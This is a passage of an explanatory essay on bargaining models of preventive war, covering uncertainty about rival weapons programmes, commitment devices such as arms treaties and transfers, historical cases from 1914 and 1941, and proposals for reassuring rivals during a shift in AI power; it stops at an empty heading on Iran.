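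The smooth rise in these percentages comes entirely from the assumed range of yields. A narrower range would make the rise steeper. Uncertainty about patience, the cost of war or the size of the shift would also smooth the rise, but each would need a realistic range.

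## Uncertainty about how large the shift will be and when it will come

The calculations so far mostly assume that both states know how much power will shift and when, but governments usually have to guess. They may not know whether a rival is working on a new weapon, how much power it would bring, or when it would be ready. These unknowns affect the decision to attack in different ways.

### When a chance of a shift is enough

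Suppose the rising side may be about to obtain a weapon that would raise its chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.7. The declining side puts the chance of this at 50 percent and expects power to stay as it is otherwise. As before, war destroys 20 percent of the territory's value, both states are very patient and the declining side sets the terms.

The declining side will keep 0.44 of the territory if the weapon arrives and 0.76 if it does not. It therefore expects 0.60 from peace, slightly more than the 0.56 it expects from fighting now, so it does not attack. The average shift is 0.20, which is below the threshold of 0.25.

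A new intelligence report then raises the chance to 80 percent. The average shift is now 0.32 and peace is worth only about 0.50, so the declining side attacks, even though its rival may have done nothing new. In this example, any estimate above 62.5 percent leads to war.

Doubt about the size of the shift has a similar effect, because only the average matters here. If the shift is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3, the declining side stays at peace, although it would have attacked had it known the shift would be 0.3. If the shift is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5, it attacks, and half the time it is fighting to prevent a shift of 0.1, which it would have accepted.

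Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, argue that not knowing what the next military technology will be usually favours peace. Most new technologies change the military balance between two states only a little, so a state with no information about the next one should expect a modest effect. Once other countries have used a weapon, everyone can estimate its effect. Bas and Coe therefore expect more preventive wars when states know what the next important weapon is and some do not yet have it.

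### Whether the rival has a programme

A rising state often decides whether to build a weapon, and it can consider the risk of being attacked when it does. Theorists call a shift *endogenous* if a state chooses it, as with a weapons programme, and *exogenous* if not, as with differences in economic growth. Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid shifts are endogenous and that this changes when we should expect war.

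A weapons programme costs money at once but adds to power only later, which gives the rival time to attack. Suppose the programme costs the rising side the equivalent of 0.04 per period. If the declining side can see the programme, it will attack before the weapon is ready, as it would before any certain jump in power from 0.3 to 0.7. The rising side would then have paid for the programme and got a war worth 0.24 to it, when it could have had the same 0.24 in peace without the programme. So it never starts the programme, and there is no war. Debs and Monteiro conclude that when states can see each other's military investments perfectly, the threat of attack is enough to deter a large and rapid shift.

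Hidden programmes remove this protection. If the declining side never attacked without proof, the rising side would build the weapon, because it would gain 0.32 for a cost of 0.04. But if the rising side always built it, the declining side would always attack, and the programme would be a waste of money. In the only stable outcome, neither side can predict what the other will do. In this example, the rising side builds the weapon 62.5 percent of the time and the declining side attacks 87.5 percent of the time. If the programme cost 0.24 instead of 0.04, the declining side would attack only 25 percent of the time, because the expense would already remove most of the incentive to build.

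In either case, 37.5 percent of the attacks hit a state that has no programme. The declining side knows this could happen, but attacking is still reasonable given what it knows at the time, because the weapon could be finished before it gets proof.

Imperfect monitoring can prevent this. If a programme costs 0.04, an 87.5 percent chance of being caught in time is enough to make building it pointless, so the declining side has no reason to attack.

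Mistaken attacks become more common when war is less destructive. If war destroyed 10 percent of the territory's value instead of 20 percent, a 28 percent chance that the programme existed would justify an attack, and up to 72 percent of attacks could be mistaken. Debs and Monteiro similarly find in their own model that a state is more likely to launch a preventive war against a rival that is not arming when such wars are more effective.

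### Iraq in 2003

Debs and Monteiro apply this argument to the American invasion of Iraq. The United States was far stronger than Iraq and expected an easy victory. It also thought an Iraqi nuclear weapon would greatly limit what it could do in the region. On their account, this combination made it willing to attack on ambiguous evidence. After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had not restarted it.

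The theory explains how a reasonable calculation could lead to war over a non-existent programme, which is hard to explain with models that assume both sides know power is about to shift. It is less clear why the United States did not wait a few more months. United Nations inspectors had been back in Iraq since November 2002, and in March 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. American officials replied that Iraq could hide a programme from inspectors. If they believed this, further inspections would have told them little. If they had other reasons for wanting the war, the uncertainty may have mattered less than Debs and Monteiro suggest.

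### When the weapon will be ready

In other cases, a government knows that its rival has a programme but not how far along it is. The United States knew about the Soviet nuclear programme, and Egypt knew about Israel's, long before either succeeded. Bas and Coe model this by giving the rising side some chance of obtaining the weapon in each period. They point out that an earlier version of Debs and Monteiro's model allows only one attempt, so a government that discovers a programme has no progress to follow and no reason to watch it for a few years before deciding.

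Suppose the declining side holds the whole territory until the weapon arrives. With an annual discount factor of 0.95, it should attack if the chance of the weapon arriving within the next year is above about 19 percent. The threshold is about 41 percent with a discount factor of 0.90 and 7.5 percent with 0.98. These thresholds are much lower than the 62.5 percent above because the weapon will arrive eventually, and the declining side is only deciding whether to accept the risk for another year.

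The chance of success usually grows as a programme advances, so the declining side has reason to put off the war and watch. Suppose it correctly estimates the yearly chance of success at 2, 5, 10, 15 and 25 percent over the first five years. With a discount factor of 0.95, it plans to attack at the start of the fifth year, but there is a 29 percent chance that the other side will already have the weapon by then. A government can therefore be taken by surprise even when its estimates are accurate and it acts sensibly on them.

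Bas and Coe think this may help explain why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the late 1940s. American intelligence thought the Soviets would most likely test a bomb by 1953, with a small chance of a test in 1951 or 1952, but the test came in 1949. Other scholars point to the material cost of a war, since the United States had sent most of its soldiers home and had few bombs, or to moral objections to an unprovoked attack. Bas and Coe reply that the United States took only two years to rearm once it decided to in 1950, and could have done so earlier if it had thought the matter urgent. They accept that their model cannot show which explanation is right, because a government that thinks it has time and one that thinks war is too costly would both leave their armies small.

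In the same model, a state has reason to hide its progress even when everyone knows about its programme. If the declining side could observe that progress, it could wait until the weapon was nearly finished and then attack. Otherwise, it has to spread its estimate of the completion date over many years, and the chance of completion in any one year may never be high enough to justify an attack.

A high chance of an early shift makes war more likely. In the early nineteenth century, some Maori tribes in northern New Zealand obtained muskets from European traders and attacked tribes that had none. Bas and Coe attribute these Musket Wars partly to the expectation that traders would soon reach the other tribes too. Muskets also made raids less dangerous for the attackers, and so made them more willing to fight, so it is hard to say how much the fear of losing the advantage added.

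War can even begin before either side has the weapon. If each side expects that whoever gets it first will attack to protect its lead, one of them may prefer to fight before that happens. Israel and Egypt both had nuclear programmes in 1967, and some historians believe that Israel went to war that June partly because it feared an Egyptian strike on its reactor at Dimona. Bas and Coe use the case to illustrate their argument but note that the historical evidence is disputed.

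### Following a hidden programme

In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), Bas and Coe add intelligence reports. The rising side's programme has an early stage and a late stage, and each year it has some chance of completing its current stage. In some years the declining side learns which stage the programme is in. It attacks at once if the programme is in the late stage, but can hold off for a while if it is still in the early stage.

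The declining side grows more suspicious the longer it goes without news of the programme. Suppose the programme has a 20 percent chance per year of completing each stage. If it has not produced a weapon one year after the last reassuring report, the chance that it has reached the late stage is 17 percent. After five years without a weapon the chance is 50 percent, and after ten it is 67 percent. At some point the declining side may attack without any new evidence. Bas and Coe call this a mistaken war if the programme was still in the early stage. In their model the declining side is wrong about how advanced the programme was, whereas in Debs and Monteiro's model there may have been no programme at all.

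Suspicion does not always grow this much. Suppose the early stage is hard, with a 10 percent chance of success per year, and the late stage is easy, with a 40 percent chance. The estimated chance that the programme has reached the late stage then never rises above 17 percent, however many years pass without a weapon. This is because a programme that had reached the late stage would probably have produced a weapon by now, and the declining side would know about it.

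In this model, a slightly faster programme makes war less likely, because the declining side does not change its plans and the weapon is more likely to arrive before an attack. If the programme becomes much faster, the declining side generally attacks so much earlier that war becomes more likely and the weapon less likely to arrive. Bas and Coe base part of this result on numerical simulations, which include some exceptions.

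Better intelligence makes mistaken wars less likely, because the declining side seldom goes many years without news. It can still make war more likely overall, because the declining side detects more programmes while they are in the late stage. But if intelligence is poor and the declining side would soon attack anyway, more frequent reports may mainly reassure it that the programme is still at an early stage, which gives the programme more time to succeed.

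### Do attacks follow the estimates?

Bas and Coe test the model on past nuclear programmes. They count a programme as close to success if the most likely range of dates in an intelligence estimate began no more than four years away. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, their data contain 219 cases. The likelihood of a preventive attack was about 6 percent when observers thought the weapon was less than four years away and 1.9 percent when they thought it was further off. Governments were more than fourteen times as likely to seriously consider an attack when they believed the weapon was near.

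The difference in actual attacks is based on few events. If the 219 cases include both groups, the two percentages imply between 4 and 13 attacks in total, so coding a few cases differently could change the ratio considerably. The much larger difference in serious consideration fits the theory better, but considering an attack is easier than carrying one out, and historians have to infer serious consideration from incomplete records.

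The intelligence data have gaps as well. For most countries, Bas and Coe had only American estimates and had to assume that other potential attackers, such as Israel, knew roughly the same. They also assumed that the United States considered attacking Libya in 2003 and that the United States or Israel considered attacking Iran in 2003 and 2005, though they had no declassified records to confirm this. They report that the overall result holds without these and their other changes to the attack data.

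Two well-known attacks do not fit the prediction. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Bas and Coe classify both programmes as far from success at the time. A government may have reason to attack a reactor early, for example because bombing it once it is operating could spread radioactive material. The best time to attack can therefore pass years before the other country is close to having a weapon.

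A government that believes a weapon is close can also make a deal. In other work, Bas and Coe find that agreements to stop a nuclear programme are most likely when the programme is rudimentary or appears close to success, and less likely in between. The later agreements have to be more generous, and a state that expects a better offer later will refuse an earlier one. The possibility of a late deal may be one reason attacks are uncommon even when a weapon seems close.

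### Learning during a war

Bargaining theorists often expect fighting to help states reach a settlement, because battles reveal how strong each side is. *Information, Commitment, and War* (Wolford, Reiter and Carrubba 2011) examines what happens when one side is also likely to grow stronger later. In its model, fighting may convince a state that its opponent will become too strong to tolerate, in which case removing the uncertainty prolongs the war.

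In the example with a 50 percent chance of a large shift, the declining side is willing to make peace. If a few months of fighting convinced it that the chance was 80 percent, it would no longer accept the same terms. Wolford and colleagues find that wars of this kind can become less likely to end in a settlement the longer they last, and that a state's aims can expand as it grows more confident that its opponent will become dangerous. A government might start out wanting to protect a border and later decide it has to destroy the opposing army. Whether more information favours peace therefore depends on what the information is.

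### Waiting for information or attacking early

Uncertainty can delay an attack because a government may soon learn that it does not need to fight. Suppose the declining side thinks there is an 80 percent chance that its rival will obtain the weapon, and that it will know for certain in a year. If no better information were coming, it would attack today and expect 0.56. If it can wait for the answer and still attack in time, it has an 80 percent chance of fighting and expecting 0.56, and a 20 percent chance of staying at peace and keeping 0.76. Waiting is therefore worth 0.60 on average, which is better than attacking today.

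If the declining side waits for the answer, the weapon may be ready first, and that side would then have to accept 0.44. The table shows how large that risk can be before waiting becomes worse than attacking. The figures come from the same example and assume that waiting does not change the odds or the cost of a war.

| Estimated chance that the weapon is coming | Highest risk of an unseen early arrival at which it still pays to wait |
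|---|---|
| 65% | 90% |
| 70% | 71% |
| 80% | 42% |
| 90% | 19% |
| 95% | 9% |

The risk in the right-hand column is the chance that a real programme finishes before the declining side learns the truth. A moderately suspicious government can accept a large risk because it has a good chance of avoiding an unnecessary war. A government that is almost certain the programme is real gains little from another report and should attack unless it is confident that it will detect the weapon before it is finished. When intelligence is poor, reports take longer to arrive and the weapon is more likely to arrive first. Doubts about a rival's progress in AI could create the same problem, although some people argue that a short period of doubt is safer because it leaves less time for a false alarm.

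The two main models also disagree about what would happen if governments could fully observe each other's programmes. In Debs and Monteiro's model, the rising side would not start a programme, and there would be no war. In Bas and Coe's, the declining side prefers to put off war while the programme is young, so the rising side can start a programme with little fear of attack, and the crisis comes later. Which model is closer to the truth depends on whether a government would attack at the first sign of a programme.

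Governments usually seem to wait rather than attack a nuclear programme. Even when a weapon seemed less than four years away, about 94 percent of the cases in Bas and Coe's data passed without an attack. Early threats may still be useful, because the data exclude programmes that states never started for fear of attack. But a government that waits may not get a later chance to decide. During the final phase of North Korea's programme, from 1995 to 2006, the United States never estimated that the country was close to success. It first considered a weapon distant and then, by 2001, according to Bas and Coe, estimated that North Korea had already obtained nuclear weapons in the mid-1990s.

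## How rising states have made restraint believable

In most of the models so far, the rising side grows stronger while its rival decides whether to attack. But war would hurt the rising side too, so it has a reason to make itself less threatening. In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) asks why the rising side would not give up some of the weapons, territory or other resources that are about to make it stronger.

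### Bargaining over the shift itself

In the running example, the declining side attacks because the rising side's chance of winning is about to jump from 0.3 to 0.7. If the rising side scraps enough ships or missiles to hold its chance down to 0.55, the declining side is no longer better off attacking. The rising side then gets 0.44 of the territory instead of the 0.24 it could expect from war. It would prefer the 0.56 that full growth would bring, but the declining side would attack before then.

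In Chadefaux's model, two fully informed states bargain over a territory and over the capabilities that decide who would win a war. They never fight, however large or rapid the shift in power. He concludes that a shift in power between two states cannot explain a war by itself, and that something must also have kept them from negotiating over the shift.

The model ends after two periods, so a state that scraps its weapons cannot rebuild them. In practice, giving up power reassures a rival only if rebuilding takes longer than the rival needs to notice and respond. Pulling troops back is easier to reverse than scrapping a battleship. On 30 July 1914, the French prime minister ordered troops to withdraw 10 kilometres from the German border, but General Joffre later reversed the order.

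After the First World War, Britain had the largest navy, but the United States had the larger economy and had announced a fleet "second to none". The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited both fleets, along with those of Japan, France and Italy, and involved destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. The treaty slowed the naval race for more than a decade. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, so the other members had two years' warning before the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

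Chadefaux suspects that rising states restrain themselves more often than the historical record shows, because a state that expects its growth to provoke an attack may quietly build less. In the eighteenth century, the French minister Choiseul deliberately kept his navy at two thirds the size of Britain's. Chadefaux's idea is plausible but hard to test, since a state may also build fewer ships because they are expensive.

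### Where such bargains fail

An army cannot hand over its training, morale or tactical skill. Chadefaux thinks this matters less than it seems, because skill makes tanks and soldiers more effective but cannot replace them, so a state can still reduce its power by giving up enough tanks. His argument is weaker for technical knowledge, since a state that scraps a weapon still knows how to build another.

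Bargains can also fail when a source of power cannot be divided, as with a first nuclear weapon. Suppose the rising side has a 0.3 chance of winning, which will rise to 0.7 if it keeps a base and fall to 0.02 if it gives the base up. Its rival will attack if it keeps the base. Giving up the base lowers its chance of winning by 0.28, which is above the threshold of 0.25, so the rising side would then have a reason to attack.

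Economic growth is harder to trade away than weapons because it pays for consumption as well as armies. Chadefaux notes that China might not be willing to grow more slowly just to reassure its neighbours. He finds that when the same resource brings both benefits and power, war can again occur if the declining side is more patient than the rising one.

A state with several rivals faces another difficulty, because concessions that reassure one of them also weaken it against the rest. Suppose a rising state has even odds in a war against a declining neighbour. A third state would later have a 20 percent chance of beating the rising state if the rising state had won that war, 80 percent if it had lost, and 68 percent if it had made concessions to avoid the war. Fighting therefore leaves the third state with an average chance of 50 percent, which is 18 percentage points lower than if the rising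 state makes concessions. In Chadefaux's model, a patient rising state would choose war if the two sides' combined losses from the war were less than 18 percent of what the territory yields in one period. He leaves out alliances, which might remove the problem or make it worse.

Domestic politics can stop a deal that would benefit the country. After the Japanese prime minister Hamaguchi signed another naval agreement in 1930, many right-wing politicians and army officers regarded it as treason, and an assassin shot him. A deal can also fail because the other side fears that the next leader will abandon it.

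### What keeps a promise in force

A state *ties its hands* when it ensures that breaking a promise would hurt it. It might make the promise publicly, so that if it broke its word, voters would punish the leader and allies would trust the country less. This works as long as the state needs the people it would disappoint. A country that became strong enough to do without allies might no longer care about losing their trust.

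*Sunk costs* are expenses that a state pays whether or not it keeps its promise. They can show how much a state cares about something, but they don't restrain it later. Fuerst (2010), in *On the Strategic Implications of Power Shifts*, found that they do nothing to reassure a declining state. Suppose a preventive war would do 20 in damage to the rising state, and dominating its rival would be worth 100 to an aggressive government and nothing to a peaceful one. The peaceful government would spend up to 20 to avoid the war. The aggressive one would spend up to 120, because it would avoid the same damage and also gain the 100 from domination. An aggressive government would therefore match anything a peaceful one was willing to spend, so the spending can't show the declining state which kind of government it faces.

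If the penalty for breaking the promise were 100 or more, even the aggressive government would have no reason to break it. Fuerst finds that such penalties and limits on military strength can both prevent an attack. Both reduce what the rising state could gain from its new power, so they can work even if its rival learns nothing about its intentions.

*Binding institutions* put part of a state's power under shared rules. In 1951, France, West Germany and four other countries created the European Coal and Steel Community to place their coal and steel industries, both essential to war, under a common authority. The authority could fine members but had no army to enforce its decisions. However, its monitoring would probably have given members early warning if one of them was preparing for war. West Germany could still grow, which Chadefaux considers an advantage over the Treaty of Versailles.

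*Giving up capabilities* restrains a rising state for as long as rebuilding them would take, provided that others can detect the rebuilding. *Transfers made in advance* need no enforcement, because the declining side already has the money or land when power shifts. In the example with a discount factor of 0.9, an extra payment of 0.64 was enough to prevent war. But the payment does not stop the stronger state from making new demands, so it must be large enough to compensate the declining side for those as well.

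### Britain and the United States, 1895–1903

The next three power shifts all ended peacefully, so they can show how peace came about but not how often these devices fail. In 1895 President Cleveland threatened to impose a border between Venezuela and British Guiana. Britain accepted arbitration, and in 1899 the tribunal gave Britain most of the disputed land. In 1901 Britain also gave up its treaty right to share control of a canal across Central America, and in 1903 the British member of another tribunal sided with the Americans over the Alaskan border.

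Britain, the declining side, made most of the concessions. Apart from the arbitration agreements, the United States did little to constrain its future power, which kept growing. An 1817 agreement limited warships on the Great Lakes, but it could not have protected Canada from an American invasion by land.

Britain had little reason to fight in any case. Its navy was far stronger than the American one in 1895, but a war would have put Canada at risk, and Britain also faced rivalry with France, Russia and Germany. Treisman (2004) argues in *Rational Appeasement* that a state with limited resources and many possible opponents may need to appease one to deter the others. If even determined states do this, conceding does not make a state look weak. The argument fits Britain well, especially once the Boer War had tied down much of its army. The disputes also concerned places that mattered much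 less to Britain than its own security, so even a much stronger United States had little to take.

In *Over the Horizon* (2017), David Edelstein offers another explanation, that leaders often cooperate with a rising state because they gain from doing so now, while its future intentions are uncertain and other threats are more urgent. On this view, Britain could put off dealing with American power because Germany and Russia were more pressing problems. This source of peace depends on a slow shift in power. If a rival could become dominant within three years, even a leader with a short time horizon would have to treat it as a present danger.

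War was therefore unattractive to Britain, and commitment devices probably made little difference in these years. The settlement also did not end the rivalry. In July 1919, Edward House, President Wilson's adviser, wrote that relations between Britain and the United States were starting to look like those between Britain and Germany before the war. The naval treaty three years later is a better example of reassurance because it required the United States to give up ships.

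### The Soviet decline

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their land-based intermediate-range missiles, and within about three years they had destroyed nearly 2,700. In December 1988, Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 men and withdraw several tank divisions from Eastern Europe. Chadefaux treats both as cases of bargaining over power. He notes that the troop cuts made a surprise attack almost impossible.

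These measures reassured the West, but the Soviet Union was the side in decline. According to the theory, the United States needed to show that it would not exploit its growing advantage. Its main assurance came in February 1990, when Secretary of State James Baker told Gorbachev that NATO, the American-led military alliance, would not move eastwards, but no treaty recorded this. Historians disagree about whether he meant only East Germany or countries further east as well. Either way, the assurance did little to restrain the United States, since NATO admitted three former Soviet allies in 1999.

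Joshua Shifrinson doubts that promises explain how rising states behave. In *Rising Titans, Falling Giants* (2018), he argues that rising states support a declining state if it could help them against other powers and exploit its weakness if it could not. He also argues that they move more cautiously while the declining state remains militarily strong. He finds that the United States pressed its advantage harder as the Soviet position in Eastern Europe collapsed.

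Nuclear weapons explain the peace better than any of these agreements. A war would have destroyed far more than half of what was at stake, so no shift in power could have justified one. The Soviet arsenal also limited what the United States could demand later, so Soviet leaders could lose an empire in Eastern Europe without expecting an invasion of their own country.

### German unification

In 1990 German unification needed the consent of the Soviet Union, France, Britain and the United States, and the united country would be richer and more populous than any of its western neighbours. A treaty signed that September limited its armed forces to 370,000 troops, fewer than the nearly 500,000 that West Germany alone had at the time. Germany also renounced nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, confirmed its existing borders and agreed that no foreign troops or nuclear weapons would be stationed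 in the former East Germany. It promised the Soviet Union 12 billion marks, plus an interest-free loan of 3 billion, largely to house and bring home the departing Soviet troops.

These terms combined limits on power with a transfer in advance. They probably helped, because the Soviet Union still had more than 300,000 soldiers in East Germany and could have obstructed unification without defeating an equal army. But using those soldiers would have risked a confrontation with NATO and ended Gorbachev's reforms, so the terms mainly persuaded him to accept something he already had strong reasons not to block.

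It is less clear that the troop ceiling restrained Germany afterwards. The German armed forces shrank to fewer than 200,000 troops, far below the treaty's limit, so something else kept them small. Germany remained in NATO, whose nuclear protection reduced its need for nuclear weapons of its own. It also had little reason to use force to get what it could gain through trade and European institutions.

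West Germany's earlier recovery is a better test of these commitment devices because France feared it and could still obstruct it after 1949 without starting a war. Fuerst finds that between 1949 and 1955 West Germany persuaded France to stop obstructing its recovery by joining the Coal and Steel Community and accepting limits on rearmament. However, the American, British and French troops in West Germany made these limits easier to enforce than limits agreed between two independent states would have been.

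In Fuerst's account of Egypt and Israel before the war of 1956, Egypt did not offer similar reassurance. President Nasser thought an Israeli attack unlikely and feared that conciliation would damage his standing at home and in the Arab world. A state that underestimates the danger of an attack may see no reason to risk political damage to prevent it.

### Restraint with powerful AI

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could reassure rivals if it seemed likely to develop AI that outperforms people at most or all cognitive tasks. Rivals might fear that it would gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others and keep doing so. Patell and Guest doubt that such an advantage is technically possible, but a rival might attack because it fears one. By restraint, they mean that the United States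 would not threaten another country's survival even if it easily could. Their proposals differ from a naval treaty, which would limit the advantage itself.

They describe two difficulties. The *power shift problem* is that a penalty that seems severe today may seem small once a country has overwhelming power. If AI made the American economy many times larger, losing a deposit of $100 billion might hardly matter. Foreign disapproval might also matter less if the country no longer needed its partners. The *type shift problem* is that the government may change. A president who sincerely promises restraint may have an aggressive successor or become more aggressive once domination is possible.

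How much doubt a rival can tolerate depends on how the harm from a preventive war compares with the harm from being dominated. If war would do it 20 units of harm and domination 100, it should attack when it sees more than a 20 percent chance that a restrained government will turn aggressive and dominate it. Patell and Guest apply this formula to a promise where the penalty for breaking it exceeds what even an aggressive government could gain. A change of government should then make no difference. The problem arises when the penalty is too small to deter the later government, which is likely if AI greatly increases the possible gains.

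They think *reducible costs* are among the more promising signals. The United States would put something valuable at risk and get it back, or keep using it, as long as it honoured its promise. For example, it could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely. That country could then seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked. A deposit returned after a fixed period would work less well, because an aggressive government could wait to attack until it had the deposit back. A very powerful United States might still attack its rival and retake the chips at the same time.

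*Foreclosure guarantees* would remove the ability to dominate other countries instead of penalizing its use. Developers might build AI systems without certain military capabilities or train them to refuse to help with an attack. A rival that was confident in such a guarantee would be completely reassured. But developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and the rival would have to check for secret systems as well as known ones. AI might also produce scientific advances that the United States could turn into weapons without further help from AI. Each system would also have to pass on the same restrictions to any successor it helped build.

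Another type of guarantee would use weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. A state might trick the sensors on its own weapons into detecting an attack that had not happened, or trick those on its opponent's weapons into missing a real one. A simpler restriction would prevent a missile from working inside another country's territory, since the missile would only have to determine its own location.

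Patell and Guest also suggest measures that require no new technology, such as giving Congress more control over covert action and the first use of force, but a poorly worded law might not help. For example, a 2014 bill covered combat operations by members of the armed forces lasting, or expected to last, more than a week, so an AI-enabled strike that took hours and involved no soldiers might have fallen outside it.

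No single measure is likely to reassure a rival that is sure the United States will gain a decisive advantage and wants to use it. Patell and Guest think a combination of policies and technical breakthroughs might, but they are more optimistic about a rival with doubts. Suppose the rival sees an 80 percent chance that such an advantage is possible, an 80 percent chance that the United States would then gain it, and a 50 percent chance that it would use the advantage to dominate. The overall chance of domination is 32 percent, above the 20 percent at which attacking makes sense for the rival. Measures that cut the last estimate to 30 percent would lower the overall chance to about 19 percent, so imperfect reassurance could prevent a war in this case.

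The 20 percent threshold depends on how bad a preventive war would be. If the war might turn nuclear, it could be almost as bad as domination, and the rival would tolerate much more danger before attacking. A rival that expected a limited strike to succeed would tolerate less.

### Mutual restraint and resilience

Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* calls for restraint by both the United States and China. They would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, instead of threatening to sabotage them. The United States would also avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggested it wanted to subjugate others. Mazarr accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to work, so his plan also calls for better intelligence, enough investment to avoid falling far behind, and above all *resilience*, the ability to withstand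 attacks and other harm from AI. Each country would disperse and protect its AI infrastructure and keep the ability to retaliate.

Mazarr assumes that superintelligence will arrive through many small advances spread unevenly across fields, so that no single moment gives one country overwhelming power. If so, leaders would have time to adjust and less reason for a preventive war. He concedes that a sudden threshold could change this. A promise not to attack would then be least reliable when a country most wanted to break it.

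In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also emphasise resilience. They want the United States to protect its AI industry and prepare to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces, whichever country leads in artificial general intelligence. They propose neither trying to win the race nor slowing it. In the bargaining model, such defences shrink the power shift because a rival would gain less military advantage from taking the lead.

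Building defences has an advantage over restraint because a declining state can begin without having to believe any promise. But if the leading country alone could protect itself against retaliation, its rival would have more to fear from its growing power.

### What a fast shift leaves time for

When power shifts over a few years, a commitment device must be ready quickly and stay in force after the shift. The table compares the main devices. The time needed to train an AI model is a rough estimate.

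| Device | Time to put in place | What happens if the state changes its mind |
|---|---|---|
| Public promise | Days | It can break the promise at once, at a cost to its reputation |
| Payment in advance | Weeks, if it has the money or can borrow it | The recipient keeps the money |
| Scrapping missiles | About three years under the 1987 treaty | It must build new missiles, which usually takes years |
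| Shared institution | About two years for the Coal and Steel Community | It can leave, but the others will probably notice |
| Training an AI model to refuse | Weeks or months | It can remove the training cheaply |
| Limits built into AI chips | Possibly several years to develop | It must bypass the limits or obtain other chips |

Payments in advance are quick and hard to reverse, but a fast shift leaves the rising side less time to raise the money. More durable physical and institutional measures take years to set up, so they would have to exist before the shift begins. A reputation for restraint also takes time to build, and it may not convince a rival that the country will stay restrained with far more power. Changes to American law can be slow too. Patell and Guest cite bills to reform war powers from 2014, 2021 and 2023, none of which passed.

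The restraint may only have to last until the rival catches up. If the rival expects that to happen within five years, a country holding American chips as security could keep them for those five years, giving both sides time to negotiate.

Starting early is also risky. Patell and Guest suggest tighter oversight of secret programmes for AI-derived weapons, but warn that announcing it could make a rival think such weapons are already on the way. They think the risk is worth taking because the announcement would be only weak evidence of a decisive advantage.

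## Preventive wars fought and not fought

Germany in 1914, Japan in 1941 and Israel in 2025 all went to war while their leaders were warning that their position would worsen if they waited. British, American and Soviet leaders had similar fears about Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union and China, but did not strike first. According to the theory, these decisions should depend on the size and speed of the expected shift and on how destructive a war would be.

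### Germany in 1914

In the summer of 1914, Russia adopted a rearmament plan, the Great Programme, which would enlarge its peacetime army by about 40 percent by 1917. French loans were also paying for railways that would bring Russian troops to the German border faster. Germany's war plan relied on defeating France in the weeks that Russia needed to mobilise, so faster railways threatened the plan. In the spring of 1914, Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German General Staff, told the foreign minister that Russia would be ready in two or three years and that Germany should fight while it still had a chance. Bethmann Hollweg, the chancellor in 1914, admitted in 1918 that the war had been preventive in a certain sense.

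Only a very large shift in power could justify a preventive war. Suppose Germany had even odds against Russia and France in 1914, expected the shift to take three years and had a discount factor of 0.95. If war destroyed 20 percent of the stakes and Germany could set the terms of peace, it should have attacked only if it expected its opponents' chance of winning to rise from 0.5 to about 0.87. If war destroyed only 10 percent, a rise to 0.71 would have been enough. Moltke's warnings suggest that he feared a shift of this size, but the hope of a short war probably mattered too.

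Van Evera (1984) blames the First World War partly on an exaggerated belief in the advantages of attacking. Moltke endorsed the principle that the offensive is the best defence, and Germany planned rapid attacks on Belgium, France and Russia. According to Good Authority, a politics website, all the continental powers planned to begin the war by attacking, though each would have done better to stay on the defensive. These plans frightened neighbouring states and made preventive war look like a way to escape the threat.

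In *Better Now Than Later* (2014), the political scientist Jack Snyder asks why all the continental great powers considered 1914 a favourable year for war. This is a harder problem for the theory because power is relative. If waiting hurt Germany, it should have helped Russia, which had good reason to make concessions until 1917 but mobilised instead. Snyder concludes that the bargaining theory of war, and rationalist explanations in general, can explain only part of what happened. Faith in attack may explain some of the rest, since it can convince both sides that they would win.

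Another reading traces the war mainly to Austria-Hungary. On 2 August 1914, the Harvard historian Albert Bushnell Hart wrote in the *New York Times* that Austrian fear of a Serbian empire was the real cause of the war. The view that Germany bore full responsibility soon replaced his, but Williamson (2014), in *July 1914 revisited and revised*, finds that that view has been losing support. Like Germany, Austria-Hungary feared decline, but it expected a slower one, with no deadline like 1917. If this reading is right, the Russian programme helps explain why Germany encouraged its ally to take risks, but not why the crisis began.

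### Japan in 1941

After Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July 1941, the United States froze Japan's assets and in effect cut off its oil. Japan bought about 80 percent of its oil from the United States and had enough in reserve for roughly two years. The American navy was also expanding, and Japanese planners expected their own fleet to fall from about 70 percent of the American fleet's size in 1941 to about 30 percent in 1944.

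The records of Japan's decision-making conferences show officials reasoning much as the theory predicts. In September, the navy's chief of staff, Nagano Osami, said that Japan was getting weaker while its enemy was getting stronger. In November, Prime Minister Tojo Hideki said he feared that Japan would become a third-class nation within two or three years if it did nothing. Monteiro and Debs classify Japan as a weak and rising state, but by then its leaders expected it to decline.

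However, the United States was already so strong that its chance of winning had little room to grow. If that chance was 0.8 in 1941, even certain victory later would have added only 0.2, less than the threshold of 0.25 when war destroys 20 percent of the stakes. But the threshold is lower when the rising side sets the terms, as the United States did when it demanded that Japan leave China as well as Indochina.

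The main objection to calling this a preventive war is that Japan could have regained its oil supply by giving up its conquests, since the United States had imposed the embargo deliberately and was willing to lift it. General Tojo had argued in October that leaving China would waste the sacrifices of the soldiers who had died there. On this reading, Japan's refusal to withdraw made war likely, and the embargo limited how long Japan could wait before fighting.

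The attack also had little chance of stopping the shift. Japan could seize oil in the Dutch East Indies and sink ships at Pearl Harbor, but it could not reach American shipyards. Admiral Yamamoto, who planned the Pearl Harbor attack, had warned that he could promise success for only six months to a year. Japan's leaders hoped the United States would then prefer a settlement to a long war.

### Iran in 2025 and 2026

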